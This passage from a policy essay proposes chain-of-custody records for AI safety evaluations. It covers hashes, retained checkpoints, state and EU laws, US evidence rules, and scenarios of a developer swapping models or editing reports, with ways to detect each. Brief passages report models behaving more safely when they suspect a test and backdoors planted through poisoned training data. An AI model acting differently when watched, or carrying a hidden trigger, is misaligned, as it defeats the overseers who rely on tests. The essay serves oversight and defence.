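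New York nearly had a much better rule. An earlier version of its bill, published by the New York State Senate, required large developers to keep information about their tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure" for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterward. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* shows that this duty was still in the bill that went to the governor, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) lists a duty to keep detailed test results in the law she signed in December 2025.

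The governor signed a replacement for New York's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the duty to keep the details of tests and copies California's narrow record-keeping rule. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The old duty would have preserved those details, but it did not mention hashes, so someone could still have repeated the right procedure on the wrong checkpoint.

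However, New York's regulator can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, so it could require a snapshot identifier and a hash in every report without a new statute. Cooley notes that California's law gives its regulator no similar power.

| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed identifier for the tested version | Unique model name, but no snapshot identifier | No | No |
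| Hash | Suggested if the provider distributes the files | No | No |
| Retained copy of the tested checkpoint | No | No | No |
| Fresh tests after a change | Yes, if the change is material | Depends on the developer's framework | Depends on the developer's framework |
| How long records last | Ten years after release | Five years, for redacted information | Five years, for redacted information |

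Both state laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knowingly presented one checkpoint's results as another's could break this rule. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable, but a company that never recorded which checkpoint it tested might struggle to show that its mistake was reasonable. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, and $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York.

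These laws are too new for courts to have settled what they mean. It is unclear whether the AI Office would accept that a hash is not "available" because a provider chose not to compute one, or whether a judge would agree that adding a new safety classifier leaves a model substantially unmodified. The text of a law also doesn't show how many companies obey it, which depends partly on how often anyone checks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

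### How a US court would treat the records

Suppose a hospital sues a developer in a US federal court, claiming that a model was less safe than the developer's report stated. The hospital has a copy of a checkpoint from the developer's servers, the log of a safety test, and the report.

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the hospital must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that each item is what the hospital claims it is. This standard is fairly easy to meet, but the evidence needed depends on the claim. An engineer's testimony could show that the file came from the developer's server. To show that the file is the checkpoint the evaluators tested, the hospital needs evidence connecting it to the test, such as a matching hash in the log.

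Since December 2017 a written certificate from a qualified person has been able to replace a witness on this point, much as US parentage laws allow for genetic test reports. Two rules apply:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers records that an electronic system generates, such as the test log. The certificate states that the system produces accurate results.
- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device or file. The certificate describes how someone verified the copy, usually by comparing its hash with the original's.

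The hospital must give the developer notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificates. A certificate under Rule 902(14) could still cover the wrong checkpoint, as a valid signature could.

A gap in the custody record would not usually keep the file out of court. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court repeated that gaps "normally go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility". The jury would hear about the gap and decide how much to trust the file. Courts tend to ask for a fuller history when an item is easy to alter or confuse with another, such as a drug or blood sample. Weights are also easy to alter, but comparing the file with a reliable hash from the day of the test would show almost certainly whether it had changed during a six-month gap.

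Companies must preserve relevant files once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and courts can penalise them for destroying such files. But a patient might be harmed two years after a model was tested, by which time the developer may have deleted the tested checkpoint in a routine clean-up. A legal duty to keep the tested checkpoint would close this gap.

### Authentic records that still fail

Authentication establishes only where a record came from. The hospital must also deal with the rule against hearsay, which generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove that they are true. Courts usually don't apply this rule to data that a machine generates on its own, because no person made the statement. The rule can apply to an evaluator's written conclusion that a model is safe, because a person made that statement.

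Whether the report is hearsay depends on who offers it. If the hospital uses the developer's report against the developer, it is not hearsay, because it is the opposing party's statement. If the developer offers the report in its own defence, it needs a hearsay exception. The most likely one covers records a business makes at the time of an event as part of its regular activity, unless the circumstances suggest they are untrustworthy. A custody log staff fill in for every test has a much better chance of qualifying than an account the company's lawyers put together after the hospital sued.

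Companies that buy AI models could also keep custody records. In *The Increasing Importance of Knowing Your Model's Provenance*, Forrest compares a model's history to a chain of custody. She advises companies to ask vendors where the base model came from, what tests it has been through and whether the customer can decline updates. If a patient is harmed, a hospital's own log of updates might be its best evidence of which version it was using at the time.

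The requirements are stricter in a criminal trial. *Melendez-Diaz* held that prosecutors could not rely on certificates from drug analysts unless the analysts testified or the defendant had already had a chance to question them. An AI evaluator whose report was used to convict someone would probably have to appear in court too.

Under Rule 702, the party offering expert evidence must also show that it is more likely than not reliable, meaning that it rests on enough data and on sound methods, properly applied. Judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and what its error rate is. A paternity laboratory can answer both questions well. An expert who claimed to have detected a substituted model from its outputs would have to explain why some tests for substitution flag honest providers that merely use different settings. A badly designed safety test is also weak evidence of safety,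 even if its log is perfectly preserved.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might try to avoid it by offering a machine's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would close this loophole by having judges apply the same reliability requirements to output that would have to meet them if it came from a witness. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments.

The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It was not in force in December 2026. Under the usual timetable, it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, and only if it passed every remaining stage, including approval by the Supreme Court and review by Congress.

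The rule could matter a great deal for evaluations in which one AI model grades another's answers. Those grades are a machine's judgement, so a party that offered them without an expert witness would have to show that the grading model was reliable. The rule would probably matter little for hashes, because anyone can recompute one.

### Who could play the accredited laboratory

Courts rely on paternity laboratories partly because an outside body has checked their competence. AI evaluators have no comparable system for tests of dangerous abilities. The EU Code requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, but they need only expertise, information security and a promise of confidentiality, not accreditation. California and New York ask developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators.

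Several kinds of organisation already do some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models by agreement with developers. They do not depend on fees from the companies they assess, but a company can usually decline to cooperate. The EU's AI Office can require access. GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* describes a panel of 60 independent experts that helps the office. Private evaluators include METR and Apollo Research.

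*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more formal system for private auditors, with four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A reader could then tell how thorough an audit was as well as whether the company passed.

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for paternity laboratories, could also apply to AI evaluators. Accredited laboratories already use it to test some software. For example, the US government validates encryption modules only after an accredited laboratory has tested them. AI companies obtain certificates under a newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how a company manages its AI work, so a certificate does not establish that anyone tested a particular checkpoint.

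The best argument for ISO/IEC 17025 is that it deals directly with custody. Laboratories must identify every test item unambiguously and consult the customer if an item does not match its description. They must also validate their methods, estimate the uncertainty of their results and manage threats to their impartiality. An evaluator that followed these rules would have to record more about which model it tested than any of the three AI laws requires.

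Accreditation would also bring regular proficiency tests. An organiser could send several evaluators a checkpoint with a manifest that did not match it, then record which evaluators noticed. Such a test would be inexpensive, and it would measure how well evaluators detect mismatches, which no published safety report now includes.

Accrediting current AI evaluation methods too early could give poor tests official approval and discourage better ones. Accreditors can assess a method only if it is stable enough to validate, and AI evaluations change constantly, as FrontierMath did. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which a DNA sample does not do. Accreditation could sensibly start with how evaluators identify models, store files and keep records, since those methods are mature, and cover the measurement of dangerous abilities later.

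Evaluators are also scarce. Under the Code, a developer may proceed without an outside evaluator if it has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. If accreditation became compulsory immediately, more developers could use this exception.

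The hardest objection is that outside evaluators may not be independent of the developer. The Code requires them to have no financial, operational or management dependence on it. But the developer normally chooses the evaluator and controls its access to the model, and an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may worry about not being invited back. Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits from them.

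The Code gives independent evaluators some protection. Developers must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable released versions of a model, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, even if the developer's ordinary terms restrict benchmarking. They normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. They also need permission to store or analyse an outside evaluator's questions and the model's answers, which helps keep the questions secret.

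Paternity laboratories also take money from the people they test. But in a disputed case, the mother and the alleged father usually want different results, so one of them has a reason to challenge a careless laboratory. When a developer pays its evaluator, there may be nobody with a similar reason to challenge careless work. A regulator could address this by choosing the evaluator and paying it from a levy on developers. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, but that money is for the regulator's own expenses, not outside tests.

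## How files differ from samples, and a custody record that allows for it

Even an evaluator with no ties to the developer needs a record of what it tested. A paternity laboratory's forms are a good starting point, but they leave out several things that matter for files.

### Copies and exact matches

Unlike a swab sealed in an envelope, a file can be in many places at once. If a sampler copies a checkpoint on Monday, the developer still has the original and can train it further on Tuesday. The sealed copy may then match a model that no customer will ever use, and holding it doesn't prove anything about the other copies.

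This changes the purpose of the list of holders. For a swab, the list is indirect evidence that nobody altered or swapped it. The recipient of a checkpoint can check directly for alteration or substitution by recomputing the hash, even if the file passed through untrustworthy hands. The list still matters for secrecy, because every copy of the weights is another that could be stolen. It matters even more for an evaluation set, because the score can become worthless if the developer obtains a single copy.

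A matching hash is also stronger evidence of identity than a DNA match. Two different files would have the same SHA-256 hash by accident about once in 10⁷⁷ comparisons, while the highest likelihood ratio that English laboratories may report in criminal cases is one billion. But DNA comparison works better on imperfect material. A partly spoiled swab can still give a useful partial profile, whereas a hash either matches or doesn't. Correcting a spelling mistake in a model's description file changes the root hash as completely as substituting a different model would. A manifest that lists each file's hash separately mostly solves this problem, because a reader can see that only the description changed.

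### Retests and later changes

A court that doubts a paternity test can usually order a fresh swab, and a fresh swab revealed the truth in Re J. But a developer can't recreate a deleted checkpoint by training again, because ordinary training does not give the same weights twice. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) therefore treats the record made during training as the only authoritative account of where a checkpoint came from.

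Keeping a copy of a model's weights is cheap. The EU Code requires developers to keep evaluation records for ten years. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a 70-billion-weight model, which takes up 140 gigabytes, for the same period would cost $336. Storing a model with two trillion weights would cost $9,600.

An old model name is a poor substitute for a copy of the model, because requests using that name may go to a newer version. Abraham and Bucknall found that Groq automatically redirects requests this way for some older Llama names.

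Even a retained copy of a model will not always repeat its answers word for word. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model, given the same input 1,000 times with random token selection switched off, produced 80 different outputs. The causes include small rounding differences that depend on how busy the computer is. The evaluator should therefore keep the original answers and decide in advance how much difference to tolerate, much as paternity laboratories allow for mutations.

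The larger difference is that developers change models on purpose. A person's DNA stays almost the same for life, so a correct paternity report from 2010 is still correct, but a safety report describes a model that the developer may retrain, quantise or replace within weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that conclusions from a short audit have a "short half-life". For its more demanding audits, it proposes certificates that automatically become invalid when something material changes.

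### The software around the weights

Any competent laboratory should get the same profile from a good swab, but a model's score can depend heavily on the inference engine, the program that runs it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights with the same prompts on the same type of GPU and changed only the engine. A 7-billion-weight reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 78.5% on school mathematics with one engine and 61.9% with another. Its vulnerability to prompts designed to defeat its safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points. Many of the other differences were small, such as the 0.09-point variation in a 30-billion-weight Qwen model's score on the same mathematics test. Nobody could have told from the hash of the weights which model would be sensitive to the engine.

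Other settings are even easier to overlook. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one model on mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length of its answers. The model got 0.08% right with a limit of eight tokens, 51.55% with 256 and 93.18% with 1,024. A careful evaluator would notice that eight tokens are too few, but the score at 256 looks like an ordinary result from a weaker model. The scoring code matters too, because three rules for finding the final answer in the same saved text gave scores between 54.59% and 90.37%.

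The system prompt, filters and routing can also change while the checkpoint stays the same, which *Frontier AI Auditing* calls "configuration drift".

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike DNA, a model may react to being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that chat or control robots, examined models' written reasoning during hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test, and in 39% of the others.

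The suspicion may not have caused the difference. The model might suspect a test mainly when the danger is obvious, for instance, and the study found no sign that suspicion systematically influenced outcomes. If suspicion does make models more careful, tests will underestimate how often they act unsafely in real use. A custody record would not reveal this, because the file is the same in both situations. Evaluators can at least measure how easily models recognise their tests and report the result beside the score, as *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

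### The five items, translated

The first five rows below are adapted from the documents that the Uniform Parentage Act lists for a paternity test. The last four have no equivalent in the Act.

| Paternity document | Checkpoint | Evaluation set |
|---|---|---|
| Names and photographs of the people who gave specimens | Snapshot identifier, hash of each file, root hash and hashing method | Version number and salted hash of the questions, answers, scoring code, prompt and tool settings |
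| Names of the people who collected them | Sampler, and the employee who gave access | Person who fixed the final version, and the authors of the questions |
| Places and dates of collection | Storage system, date and training step | Date of the commitment, which must come before the developer submits a model |
| Names of the people who received them at the laboratory | Evaluator's staff who received the copy | Everyone who opened the set, and any company whose computers processed the questions |
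| Dates of receipt | Date, and the hash the evaluator calculated on receipt | Date and purpose of each access |
| None | Permitted transformations, with the software, settings, and hashes before and after | Permitted corrections, with a list of differences between versions |
| None | Served configuration: engine, precision, answer limit, system prompt, filters and routing | Configuration used in the test |
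| None | Copies made, with holder, purpose and deletion date | Copies made, including any the developer has |
| None | Retained copy, with its holder, expiry date and the software needed to run it | Retained set and the model's original answers |

The photograph is the hardest item to find an equivalent for. It connects a swab to a man who exists independently of the paperwork and whom the mother can recognise. Readers of a safety report mostly want to know about the version customers will use, which usually has not been released at the time of the test. The sampler can certify only which file the developer was preparing to release, so the record has to continue through the release and after it.

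The record has to include the hash from the start, because a model's name is not enough to recover it later. The archive for *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026), a study of AI agents, kept the names of three public models but not their exact revisions, so the paper advises against claiming bit-for-bit identity based on the names. Verma recommends an automatic check that rejects any run whose record has missing fields or a revision label that can later point to different files.

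A model's custody record should have a field for permitted transformations, which determine whether a changed file still counts as the tested model. Paternity forms don't need this field because nobody should alter a swab. The developer should list the transformations before the test, and the evaluator should test the version that results from them. If the evaluator tests only the original, the report should say so.

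Evaluators often leave out the configuration. Verma cites a survey of machine-learning papers in which researchers ran language models on their own computers. Among the papers that released no code, only about 36% named the engine. Writing down the configuration takes almost no effort, but evaluators should do it before the run, since a record reconstructed afterwards may miss the setting that changed the score.

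### An illustrative record

The company, dates and hashes in this example are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters. A developer called Alder is about to release Alder-3, a model with 70 billion weights, and plans to serve it at 8 bits per weight.

| Date | Step | Entry | Signed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | The evaluator fixes its questions | Salted hash 3ae9, in a public log | Evaluator |
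| 1 March | Alder freezes the checkpoint | Training step 412,000; hash 7be2, logged automatically by the training system | Alder |
| 2 March | The sampler copies the checkpoint from Alder's release system | The sampler's own program also gives 7be2 | Sampler and Alder |
| 3 March | Alder makes the 8-bit version while the sampler watches | Software and settings; 7be2 before, c05d after; encrypted copies of both retained | Sampler and Alder |
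| 4–15 March | The evaluator tests the 8-bit version in protected hardware | The hardware reports c05d; system prompt 4, filter 2; all answers saved | Evaluator |
| 16 March | The evaluator publishes its report | The report names c05d and 3ae9; its own hash, 91d0, goes into the public log | Evaluator |
| 20 March | Alder releases the model | c05d, system prompt 4, filter 2 | Alder |
| 9 June | The sampler checks the public service | 200 answers from an ordinary account, compared with the retained copy | Sampler |

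The sampler keeps the encrypted copies, so Alder can't delete them. Alder and the sampler each hold half of the key, so the sampler can't read the weights without Alder. Alder could still block a later check by claiming to have lost its half. The rules should therefore treat a lost half as a failed check.

### Who takes the sample, and at what cost

A regulator could appoint the sampler. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets conditions for evaluators that would also suit samplers. AI companies should not own, govern or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.

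Some outsiders already have the kind of access a sampler would need. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to that of employees, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Such a team could see which checkpoint the company was preparing to release and act as sampler for a different evaluator.

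But companies still decide which outside evaluators get access to their models. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

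Developers may object that neutral access is too expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a short audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and that the most demanding kinds could cost several million dollars a year. Most of that would pay for testing, interviews and monitoring. If two samplers spent two days at Alder and each charged $2,000 a day, the visit would cost $8,000, or about 1% to 3% of the cost of a short audit. Spot checks would add to the cost of the visit, because the sampler needs hardware that can run the retained copy. The burden would be heavier for a small company that released a new version every week, so it would make sense to require a visit only for versions that a safety report covers.

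The objection about secrets is more serious, because a stolen checkpoint can't be recovered and leaked questions can't be made secret again. But nobody outside Alder needs to see the weights to take a sample. The sampler can run a hashing program that Alder has inspected and leave with a hash and an encrypted file.

The test itself can also keep each side's material secret from the other. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a pilot in which outside evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with private questions inside a protected area of an NVIDIA GPU. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the two evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute had used only public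 material, including the old model GPT-2, so no secrets were at risk.

The pilot is good evidence that such tests are practical, though the accounts of it come from the participants. Flash-Lite is one of Google's lighter models, and the test ran on Google's cloud, so Google had physical access to the hardware.

Evaluators who examine a model's internal workings will need more than this. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* considers the protected hardware ready for use, but the tools that would let evaluators study a model without seeing its weights still have to be built and tested. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that companies and governments not let security concerns stand in the way of safety-critical evaluations.

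### A swap before sealing

Suppose Alder has two versions of its model. The first reliably refuses dangerous requests, while the second is more useful to customers but refuses such requests less reliably. Alder wants the evaluator to test the first version but plans to release the second.

As a first safeguard, the sampler copies the file from the system that will release the model, rather than accepting one from a folder Alder has prepared. If Alder replaces the file later, the released version will have a different hash. But Alder writes the release entry and could falsely enter the original hash, c05d, so the swap may go undetected until the June check.

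The record would also reveal some insider tampering. If an employee altered the weights after training but before the sampler arrived, the sampler's hash would differ from the one the training system had logged. This check works only if the employee could not edit the log.

Poisoned training data would go unnoticed, because every hash in the record would still match. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

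A cryptographer might argue that Alder doesn't need a human witness. If protected hardware ran both the test and the public service, and attestation showed the same hash each time, Alder would gain nothing by presenting the careful version, because customers would get that version too. The argument is right about this swap, as long as the hardware is secure. Zero-knowledge proofs are not yet a practical alternative. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights.

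The hardware can verify only what it runs. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that developers also have internal research models, previews for partners and versions for particular customers, any of which could be riskier than the public model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught a recent incident involving Hugging Face, because the incident arose much earlier in development. A witness inside the company can ask which other versions are in use and compare the answer with what staff are doing. Better cryptography would let the witness spend less time checking files and more time on these questions.

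### A swap after sealing

Suppose that on 4 March an Alder employee replaces the 8-bit file with an earlier checkpoint that did well on similar tests. When the protected hardware loads the checkpoint, it calculates a hash other than c05d, and the evaluator stops the test.

A swap is easier to detect with files than with samples. If somebody swapped a swab and resealed the envelope neatly, the laboratory might never notice. A swapped file would have a different hash, but to catch it the evaluator has to compare the hash from the hardware with the one the sampler signed. If the evaluator took the expected hash from an email sent by the employee who swapped the file, the two would match.

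A mismatch does not show who changed the file or why. The employee may have chosen the wrong folder or saved the model in a different format by mistake. The list of copies narrows the search, because it shows who had access between the sampler's visit and the test.

If Alder had offered only API access, the evaluator could not have hashed the file, and this swap would have been as hard to detect as a swap made at serving.

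### A swap at serving

In May Alder runs short of computing power and sends a third of its requests to a 4-bit copy. The release entry still gives c05d. The sampler can detect the change with a method based on the one in *DiFR*:

1. It sends questions from an ordinary account, with random token selection switched off, and saves the answers.
2. It then asks Alder for its half of the key and loads the retained copy into protected hardware. Asking only now prevents Alder from switching back to the right model for the check.
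3. It feeds each question and answer into the retained copy, which shows the token the copy would have chosen at each position.
4. Where the tokens differ, it measures how strongly the copy preferred its own choice.
5. It compares the differences with those from honest runs on several types of hardware.

When Karvonen and colleagues compared honest runs of the same model, more than 98% of the tokens matched. Their method distinguished 4-bit copies almost perfectly with 300 tokens of output. If Alder's answers are about that long, the sampler can judge each one separately and notice that about a third came from a different copy. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when the service and the checker used different GPUs.

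The method depends on other entries in the record. The sampler needs the exact system prompt, because a different prompt would change the answers. If the service hides the model's reasoning, as many do, the sampler lacks part of the text that led to the answer and would have to use a less precise test.

Short swaps can also go undetected. If Alder used the 4-bit copy on only two days in a 90-day period, a check on one random day would have about a 2% chance of falling on one of them. Checks on 20 random days would raise this to about 40%. Alder might also recognise the sampler's account and give it the right model every time, so the sampler should use several accounts that look like ordinary customers' accounts.

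Alder might ask why it needs the rest of the record if output monitoring can detect such swaps. Monitoring does catch some faults that hashes miss. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug that kept Anthropic's service from choosing the most likely tokens, so Thai or Chinese characters sometimes appeared in answers to English questions. The bug went undetected for weeks, and checking the weights alone would not have revealed it.

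But monitoring requires a reference sample, which the sealed copy supplies. Without it, the sampler might show that the service had changed since March, but not whether the March version was the one in the safety report.

### An edited report

Suppose the evaluator reports that Alder-3 complied with 48 of 400 dangerous requests, and Alder changes the 48 to 8 before publishing the report. Anyone who hashes Alder's version will get a value other than 91d0 and can use the public log to find the original.

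Software can make some of these links automatically. *AcroMELD* (2026), a project on recovering fillable forms from PDF files, hashes its chosen checkpoint and its final report and stores the hashes in files that the program can create but not overwrite. A reader can then confirm which checkpoint the report describes. The hashes do not make an experiment correct, as the paper notes.

The hash is useful only if readers know that the original exists. The evaluator should therefore publish the report directly, just as a laboratory sends the result of a court-directed paternity test to the court. AI Evaluator Forum also wants evaluators to have full editorial control, which would prevent a developer from demanding changes before publication.

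A developer can mislead people without editing anything. Alder could quote one good result accurately and ignore the bad ones, and the hash would still match. It could also hire three evaluators and publish only the most favourable report. The list of copies would help here, because it would show that three evaluators had received the checkpoint.

The hash also does not protect against an evaluator that falsifies its own report before signing it, as the analyst in Colorado did with her DNA results. A second evaluator could rescore the test from the saved answers, unless the first had altered those too. The hardware could prevent that by signing the answers as the model produced them.
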